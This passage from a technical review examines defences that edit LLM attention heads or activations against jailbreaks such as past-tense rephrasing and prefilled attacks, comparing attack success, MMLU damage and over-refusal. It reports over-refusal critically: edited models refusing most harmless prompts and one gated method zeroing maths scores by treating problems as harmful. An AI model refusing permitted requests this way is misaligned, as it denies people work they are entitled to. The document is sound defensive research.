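| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | no massive activations found |

Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models collapse. In every model with massive activations, replacing those activations with their averages did almost no harm.

### How an edited head could reach the massive activations

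SEAL, ASGuard and AttentionSwitch scale the outputs of attention heads, while massive activations arise in feed-forward layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear at a single layer, in models of different sizes and families, and that the residual stream carries them to later layers. Editing a head could therefore alter these activations if the head comes before that layer and affects its input.

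Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the cause to one channel of that input, which in Llama-3.2-1B is channel 894 at the second feed-forward layer. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the token that developed massive activations, while every other channel at that token had a magnitude below 2. To test whether the channel was the cause, they fed the layer random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved a vector's largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. They found such a channel in six models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

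The feed-forward layers in these models multiply two projections of the input. When the input x is large, both projections grow in proportion to it, so their product, and with it the massive activation, grows with x². Raising the input by 20% raises the output by about 44%, so a modest change to an early head could have a much larger effect later in the network.

It is still unclear why models develop massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) examines how they emerge during training and whether a model's depth, width and number of attention heads predict them. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link them to resistance to small changes in the input. In their account, massive activations keep the model's internal vectors away from points where its response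 changes abruptly. If they are right, an edit that weakens massive activations could make a model less stable even if its average scores do not fall.

The first token can attend only to itself, and in most chat models it is always the same start-of-text marker. A fixed scaling vector therefore changes the activations at this position in the same way on every prompt, and all later tokens can attend to the result. To test whether this lowers the MMLU score, an editor can leave the first position unscaled and measure MMLU again. A more general test is to restore the edited model's massive activations to their original values, as Yu and colleagues did after removing the super weight, and see how much of the lost MMLU score returns, since that part of the loss came through these activations.

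### Normalisation passes the change on

Before each attention and feed-forward step, most current models apply RMS normalisation, which divides the vector at each position by its root mean square:

n_j = w_j x_j / RMS(x),  RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here d is the number of channels and w_j is the fixed weight for channel j. The full formula also adds a tiny constant under the root. A large channel dominates the denominator, so changing it changes every other channel after normalisation. For example, if the vector is (12, 1, −1, 2) and every w_j is 1, scaling only the first channel also changes the other three after normalisation.

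| Multiplier on the first channel | Vector | RMS | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 1, −1, 2) | 6.12 | (1.96, 0.16, −0.16, 0.33) |
| 0.5 | (6, 1, −1, 2) | 3.24 | (1.85, 0.31, −0.31, 0.62) |
| 0 | (0, 1, −1, 2) | 1.22 | (0, 0.82, −0.82, 1.63) |
| 1.5 | (18, 1, −1, 2) | 9.08 | (1.98, 0.11, −0.11, 0.22) |

Halving the first channel lowers its own normalised value by only 6% but raises the other three by 89%. The next layer receives these larger values, although the three channels keep the same proportions to one another.

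A real edit scales one head's contribution, not the whole residual stream. Suppose a head contributes 3 of the first channel's value of 12 and nothing to the other channels. Doubling the head's output raises that channel to 15 and lowers the other three channels' normalised values by 19%. If the head contributes only to small channels, doubling its output barely changes the normalisation denominator.

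Some models, such as Gemma-2 and OLMo-2, also normalise the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, so strengthening one head weakens the others. But OLMo-2 lost only one MMLU point under ASGuard's scaling, so this step doesn't have to cause serious damage.

The formula guarantees that this effect exists, but nobody seems to have measured its size in a scaling edit. An editor could measure it by running the original and edited models on the same text and making the edited model divide by the original's RMS values. If most of the lost ability returns, the altered denominators caused most of the damage.

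### Training that ignores other tasks

ASGuard's loss does not include other tasks, and Adam can move a multiplier a long way even if this hardly helps against the attack.

Suppose an edit has two multipliers, a and b. Moving a by d lowers the target loss by d, while moving b by d lowers it by only 0.01d. Moving a has no effect on an unrelated task, but moving b by d raises the loss on that task by 5d². If Adam moves both by 0.3, the target loss falls by 0.303 and the unrelated loss rises by 0.45. Moving b causes all of the damage and only 1% of the benefit. If the training loss also included the unrelated task with equal weight, the best distance for b would be 0.001, and the edit would keep 99% of its benefit with almost no harm.

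Training only a few weights can still damage a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, updating only between 100 and 8,192 weights, chosen as the most likely super weights. The training loss fell, but accuracy on new questions dropped from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%.

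Subramanian and colleagues argue that the important weights changed without matching changes in the frozen weights around them. Multipliers on important heads could cause the same problem, and in ASGuard, scaling the chosen heads lowered Llama's MMLU score more than scaling random heads did. The parallel is loose, though, because ASGuard changed activations instead of weights and the drop in score was much smaller.

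Nobody has retrained a damaging scaling edit with harmless examples to see whether the damage disappears. Resetting small groups of multipliers to 1 can also reveal needless changes in a finished edit. If resetting a group restores an unrelated ability without letting more attacks through, the edit did not need those changes, and a better loss would probably have prevented them. If the defence weakens as the ability returns, the two probably depend on the same channels. Divergence on ordinary text is a more practical measure than MMLU here because this test needs many runs.

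### The unexplained loss in Gemma-2

Nobody appears to have determined why scaling nine heads made Gemma-2-9B lose nearly half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. Park and colleagues present the loss as a limitation of scaling without the fine-tuning stage, but do not examine which heads or channels caused it. Obidov and colleagues reran ASGuard on Gemma-3-27B with much weaker training of the multipliers, and that model's score fell by at most 0.3 points.

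The loss of massive activations is an unlikely cause. When Owen and colleagues removed them from Gemma-2-9B altogether, perplexity rose by only 11%. However, they tested the pre-trained model, while Park and colleagues edited the chat version. Subramanian and colleagues set the chat version's two largest feed-forward output weights to zero, and its ARC-Easy score fell from 85.9% to 85.8%.

That second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because searching for the largest weights can miss super weights. Zeroing the two largest weights in Llama-3.1-8B also did nothing. But in the closely related Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues' method used spikes in the activations to locate three weights, and zeroing those cut accuracy from 80.8% to 25.1%.

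Removing the nine heads did little harm, so amplified or reversed channels are a better explanation for the damage. If Park and colleagues used Adam, 15 steps in one direction at their learning rate of 0.07 would move a multiplier from 1 to about 2 or about 0. Further steps downwards would make the multiplier negative and reverse the channel's sign.

The position of the heads may also matter. Four of the nine heads scaled in Gemma are in the first five layers, so changes to them pass through almost the entire model. But six of the ten heads scaled in OLMo-2 are in its first two layers, and that model lost only one point. Since Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2, editing early layers may be dangerous mainly in models with massive activations. This is a guess based on two models, which also had different training settings.

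Two tests on the existing scaling vector could narrow down the cause of the damage. Limiting every multiplier to between 0 and 1 would remove all amplification and sign reversal. Resetting the multipliers for the four early heads to 1 would show how much of the damage comes from those heads. Neither test needs new training, only another run of MMLU.

### Are small models more fragile?

Park and colleagues base their warning about small models, such as the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3-mini, on the earlier work on steering refusal and their own study of temporal heads, but they did not test it. They also expect ASGuard to transfer less directly to models trained by distillation (learning from another model's outputs) or on synthetic data.

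Other work shows that Phi-3-mini is sensitive to small edits in its feed-forward layers. Yu and colleagues found six super weights there, the most in any model they examined. When Subramanian and colleagues set all six to zero, the model's ARC-Easy score fell from 81.9% to 34.3%. This doesn't show that its attention heads are fragile, and larger models can be just as vulnerable. Removing a single weight from Mistral-7B lowered its score from 80.3% to 25.6%.

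Size alone is also a poor guide to how much a model depends on massive activations. Removing them did far more harm to Gemma-2-2B than to Gemma-2-9B, which fits the idea that small models are more fragile. In the Gemma-3 family, however, removing them raised perplexity from 9.8 to 10.2 in the one-billion-weight model and from 6.9 to 172 in the four-billion-weight model. Testing the claim about heads directly would require making the same scaling edit in several sizes of one model family, matching the edits on their target effect, and comparing the losses.

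## Limiting and repairing the damage

Scaling alone lowered the MMLU scores of all four models tested in ASGuard by at least one point, and Gemma-2-9B's by nearly 22. Park and colleagues recovered almost all of this loss by using the scaling vector only during training and then removing it. But the repaired models still refuse far more harmless requests than the originals did. Other researchers leave the edit in place and try to limit its effect on harmless inputs. They developed their methods mainly for steering vectors, so there is only indirect evidence that these methods would help with scaling.

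### Preventative fine-tuning

Park and colleagues call their repair preventative fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. Fit a scaling vector to the chosen heads as before, but with a higher learning rate and more passes, so that it is stronger than a vector meant for use on its own.
2. Freeze the vector and leave it active.
3. Train the model's weights to refuse past-tense attacks.
4. Remove the vector and keep the new weights.

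The loss in the third step is

L(θ) = −E[log P(y_refusal | x; θ, s*)]

where θ stands for the model's weights and s* for the frozen scaling vector. It has the same form as the loss for the scaling stage, except that training now changes the weights and not the vector. As written, it covers only refusals, so it still does nothing to protect answers to harmless requests.

| Model | Fitting the vector | Learning rate × passes, relative to scaling alone | Learning rate for the weights |
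|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09, 7 passes | 4.2 times | 0.000009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1, 9 passes | 6 times | 0.000015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.09, 9 passes | 2.3 times | 0.000007 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.1, 9 passes | 6 times | 0.000015 |

Park and colleagues train the weights for a single pass over the data. They expect the active vector to work as a kind of regularisation by discouraging use of the vulnerable pathway, so that the model has to learn another route to a refusal and keeps it once the vector is gone. They remove the vector partly because leaving it in would make the model refuse too often.

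Another way to look at the third step is that the vector was itself trained to produce refusals, so the weights need to change less to fit the examples while it is active. If a refusal token has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). A vector that raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 shrinks the size of this gradient from 0.9 to 0.1. Adam rescales gradients, so its steps do not shrink in the same proportion. But once the model fits the examples, successive steps tend to point in different directions and partly cancel.

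### Preventative steering with persona vectors

The idea comes from preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data, so it does not learn the unwanted change.

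In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cut-off. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to hallucinate. Steering the model after fine-tuning returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering also kept hallucination at its original level, but with 79% accuracy on the new facts and little or no loss in MMLU score.

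ASGuard reverses this, because its frozen vector supplies the wanted behaviour (refusal) rather than the unwanted one. By the logic of preventative steering, the weights should learn less refusal, and some of it should be lost when the vector is removed. Work on related methods supports this. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen LoRA in place of the steering vector and found that the training loss started lower when the LoRA already supplied the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which supplies the trait through a prompt, suggests that a model trained this way may show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. So ASGuard's vector may mainly reduce how much refusal the weights learn, rather than guide them to a new route.

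Chen and Arditi measured side effects with MMLU, which can miss changes in refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method at 13 strengths on three models. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 77%. Part of this drop reflects a recovery, because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusal. Each result comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, but the changes are large enough to show that a frozen vector can alter refusal substantially during training with little effect on MMLU.

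### Knowledge recovers but over-refusal does not

The full ASGuard method had the following effects. The last column gives d′, the signal detection measure used earlier, which is higher when a model is better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones.

| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 | 68.2 → 68.2 | 1.76 → 1.36 |
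| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 | 74.2 → 74.0 | 1.96 → 1.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 | 72.2 → 72.2 | 1.30 → 1.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 | 60.5 → 60.6 | 1.60 → 1.46 |

The MMLU result is excellent, but it is less surprising than it looks because removing the vector also removes any damage it was doing. The only remaining change to the model is one pass of fine-tuning at a low learning rate, and on Llama even plain fine-tuning lowered the score by only about half a point.

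Plain fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score by at least seven points. ASGuard avoided this loss, but Park and colleagues used a lower learning rate for ASGuard than for plain fine-tuning. They did not run the same refusal training without a vector, so the vector's contribution is unknown.

Over-refusal rose by 17 to 58 points, and on Qwen it is more than five times as high as before the edit. These figures don't support, in any absolute sense, the claim in Park and colleagues' abstract that the method works while "minimizing over refusal". Fine-tuning did not repair the over-refusal that scaling had caused. It left the rate almost unchanged on Llama and raised it by 16 to 28 points on the other three models. The fall in d′ on all four models means that they became more likely to refuse and slightly worse at distinguishing what they should refuse from what they shouldn't.

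The claim is better supported as a comparison with other strong defences. On Llama, ASGuard let through slightly fewer attacks than RepBend, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 11 percentage points lower. On Qwen and OLMo, only fine-tuning with 30% refusals stopped as many attacks as ASGuard, and it pushed over-refusal above 90%. The 67% over-refusal rate comes from prompts chosen to look harmful, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses everyday requests. But a model can also handle ordinary requests worse, as OpenChat did when Obidov and colleagues ran the full method on it.

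Training the Llama model against past-tense attacks also made it more resistant to two other attacks. It answered 1% of requests containing an optimised string of characters, down from 15%, and 15% of requests written as formal logic, down from 30%. When Park and colleagues applied the method separately to each of these attacks, using the heads they had found for it, the rates were similar, at 1% and 13%. A general shift towards refusal explains these results better than the repair of one narrow pathway.

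### The full method on random heads

Park and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on the ten random Llama heads from their scaling control. The table compares the result with ASGuard and with plain fine-tuning on 30% refusals, which uses no vector.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | Toxic requests refused | Over-refusal | MMLU | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven chosen heads | 8% | 96.4% | 66.8% | 68.2 | 1.36 |
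| Ten random heads | 5% | 98.9% | 89.0% | 68.2 | 1.06 |
| No vector, 30% refusals | 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 67.7 | 0.55 |

The random heads defended equally well and gave the same MMLU score. The attack test had 100 requests, too few to distinguish 5% from 8%. Finding the right heads was therefore unnecessary for stopping the attacks or preserving knowledge.

The choice of heads did matter for over-refusal, which was 22 points lower with the chosen heads. This difference is far larger than sampling error on about 1,000 prompts, but it comes from one draw of random heads and one training run. It also fits the idea that the vector acts as a brake. Scaling the random heads had produced much less refusal than scaling the chosen ones, so fine-tuning presumably had to change the weights more. Over-refusal then rose from 43% to 89% during fine-tuning with the random heads, but barely changed with the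 chosen ones. An editor could test this explanation by running the same refusal training with no vector and with vectors of several strengths, and recording the loss at the start of each run.

Park and colleagues conclude that the method works best on the heads from the circuits, but their own summary score is almost the same for random heads. The score averages the fall in attack success, in percentage points, with the R-Score. ASGuard scores 52.9, and the random heads score 52.8 by the same formula, because blocking three more attacks almost makes up for 22 points of over-refusal.

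### The repaired model

Park and colleagues rebuilt Llama's circuits from the new weights, using the same prompts and thresholds, to see what had happened to the chosen heads. Ten of the 11 had dropped out of the list for past-tense attacks. Only L0H3 remained, and L14H24 and L18H0 had joined it. Those two heads had earlier appeared in the circuits of both successful and failed attacks.

This is weaker evidence of a repaired pathway than it seems. The original circuits explained why the model answered a past-tense request after refusing the present-tense version. The new model refuses nearly all of these requests in both tenses, so there is little difference left to explain, regardless of what the heads now do.

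The classifiers that read tense from each head's output suggest that the heads still carry that information. Accuracy for L10H19 rose from 71.88% to 73.44%, which Park and colleagues interpret as fine-tuning having sharpened the head's function. Both figures are multiples of 1/64, so if the test had 64 prompts, the rise amounts to one more correct classification. The researchers also ran these classifiers with the scaling vector switched back on, although nobody would use the finished model that way.

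A developer can inspect, weaken or reset a scaling vector one number at a time. Preventative fine-tuning, which ASGuard uses to repair the damage, can change any of the model's weights and leaves an ordinary fine-tuned model. Undoing it requires a saved copy of the original. For anyone who chose scaling because it is compact and reversible, ASGuard loses both advantages, so the relevant comparison is with other kinds of fine-tuning.

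### Weaker multipliers

The simplest way to reduce damage without retraining the model is to move every multiplier part of the way back to 1. None of the three main scaling studies tested this, but Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Steering Without Side Effects*, 2024) ran a similar test on steering vectors that make Llama-2-7B more cautious. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10. A "prefilled" attack starts the model's answer with the opening words of a harmful one.

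| Llama-2-7B | Strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilled attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

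With the original weights, the damage grew faster than the strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 lowered the MT-Bench score by about half a point, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the score by another 1.4 points. But most of the protection also came from that second increase. At a strength of 0.5, the vector stopped only three more of the 50 prefilled attacks than at 0. A weaker edit is worth testing because it needs no training, but it may do very little.

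### Training the model to tolerate the edit

KL-then-steer, the method in the second group of rows, is an early attempt to get rid of the side effects and keep the edit. Stickland and colleagues first trained the model so that steering would hardly change its answers to harmless questions, and then steered it. The training minimises

E_v[KL(p_v(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x))]

where x is a harmless question, p₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token, and p_v is the distribution of the model in training with a steering vector v active. They drew a new vector and a random strength for each batch, left some batches unsteered so that the model would also work without steering, and trained a LoRA of rank 128.

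Taken literally, this objective would teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Steering still worked on jailbreaks because the training questions were ordinary, and jailbreaks look different enough that what the model had learned about cancelling the vector did not carry over to them. The method therefore depends on attacks looking different from the harmless training data, and it might work less well against attacks that read as naturally as a request rephrased in the past tense.

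At a strength of 0.5, KL-then-steer recovered most of the lost MT-Bench score, but at 0.75 it recovered only about a quarter. Plain fine-tuning on harmless and harmful examples did better than KL-then-steer at either strength, with fewer successful jailbreaks and an MT-Bench score of 6.43. Combining this fine-tuning with KL-then-steer and light steering reduced the jailbreak success rate only slightly further, to 13.5%, with a score of 6.30. Stickland and colleagues recommend steering as an addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

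The procedure could be applied to a scaling vector as well as an added one. An editor could keep the scaling vector active and train a LoRA on ordinary text until the predictions match the original model's. Preventative fine-tuning also trains the weights while a fixed vector is active, but it trains them on refusals and then removes the vector.

### Applying the edit only when an input calls for it

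Stickland and colleagues also tried steering the model only on prompts that Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, flagged as unsafe. It flagged 70% of the prompts in their attack test and none of those in MT-Bench. With this filter, steering the original model worked about as well as using KL-then-steer, which retrains the model, without a filter.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* makes this decision for each token and layer. If T is any edit and t is the activation at one token, the method replaces T(t) with

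(1 − g)t + g·T(t),  g = σ(θ · t + b)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a scaling edit, T(t) = s ⊙ t, and the formula becomes

[1 + g(s − 1)] ⊙ t

which is the earlier formula for a weaker edit, with the gate g as its strength.

The gate can be fitted without retraining the edit. The published version runs the model on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, averages the activations over each sentence, reduces them to five dimensions and fits a logistic regression in each layer. The gate adds little computation, but it prevents the edit from being merged into the weights. AttentionSwitch's query-dependent factors serve much the same purpose and have the same drawback.

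The table shows results for LinEAS, the scale-and-shift method described earlier. Each cell gives the toxicity rate, then the MMLU score. For every method, the table uses the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%.

| Model | Unedited | LinEAS | LinEAS with a gate | Gate and edit trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
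| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5%, 60.8 | 9.8%, 59.2 | 4.0%, 59.5 | 5.2%, 60.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5%, 53.1 | 6.5%, 52.0 | 2.3%, 51.6 | 1.6%, 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4%, 74.2 | 15.6%, 73.6 | 12.8%, 73.8 | 12.9%, 74.2 |

Every method was allowed the same amount of damage, so the benefit of the gate appears mostly as lower toxicity. On the two small models, the gate cut the remaining toxicity by more than half at about the same MMLU score. The improvement on Qwen2.5-7B was modest.

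A gate depends on how well its classifier separates the two kinds of text. If a layer's activations can't distinguish them, g stays near 0.5 and every harmless input gets half the edit. Worse, the classifier can confidently misclassify a whole subject. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier conditional method that switches on a refusal vector when a prompt resembles harmful ones. With that method, all three models scored zero on two mathematics tests, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. The neutral examples should therefore include mathematics, code and anything else the model needs to handle.

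Jailbreaks pose the opposite risk because they are designed to make harmful requests look harmless. A gate can still work if the model internally represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse it, which is how Park and colleagues interpret the past-tense attack.

### Using directions that harmless inputs leave free

Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer adds λΔh to an activation h, without a separate gate. Here λ sets the strength, and the matrix Δ is chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

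They first collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b, and find the directions in which these activations are close to zero. These are the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues. If the columns of U are those eigenvectors, P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation h that lies in those directions. The final matrix is Δ = MP, and a regularised least-squares formula gives the M that brings MPh closest to r on harmful prompts.

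Suppose a model has two channels and harmless activations are always multiples of (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) is then free. P turns the harmless activation (2, 2) into (0, 0), so the edit doesn't change it. P turns the harmful activation (3, 1) into (1, −1), which M can map to the refusal vector r. A harmless activation that deviates slightly, such as (2.2, 2), becomes (0.1, −0.1) and receives a tenth of r. Real activations have no completely free directions, so the protection is approximate.

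The same example shows a limit of channel scaling. Both channels are active on harmless inputs, so scaling either one disturbs those inputs, even though there is a direction in which they have no component. AlphaSteer can use that direction because its matrix mixes channels. This requires a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 16.8 million numbers, for each edited layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

Sheng and colleagues tested three of the models that ASGuard edits. In the AlpacaEval column, a score of 50 means a judge finds the answers as good as the unedited model's.

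| Model | Attacks stopped (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 91.9 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 45 → 46 | 81 → 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 67 → 65 | 96 → 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 98.2 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 50.0 → 48.5 | 44 → 43 | 79 → 79 |

Adding the same refusal vector to every prompt stopped nearly all attacks, but Llama then answered only 4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and Gemma scored zero on both mathematics tests. The restriction to free directions clearly prevents most of that damage. Smaller losses are harder to rule out because the mathematics scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that each test had 100 problems and that most scores have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Even with the restriction, over-refusal rose slightly on all three models.

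AlphaSteer also seems to need more data than a simple gate. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* applied AlphaSteer to toxic language under the same limits on damage, toxicity fell to 11.4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.9% on Gemma-2-2B and 16.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. LinEAS with a gate reached lower toxicity on all three models. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, since a few dozen sentences are far too few to determine a matrix with millions of entries.
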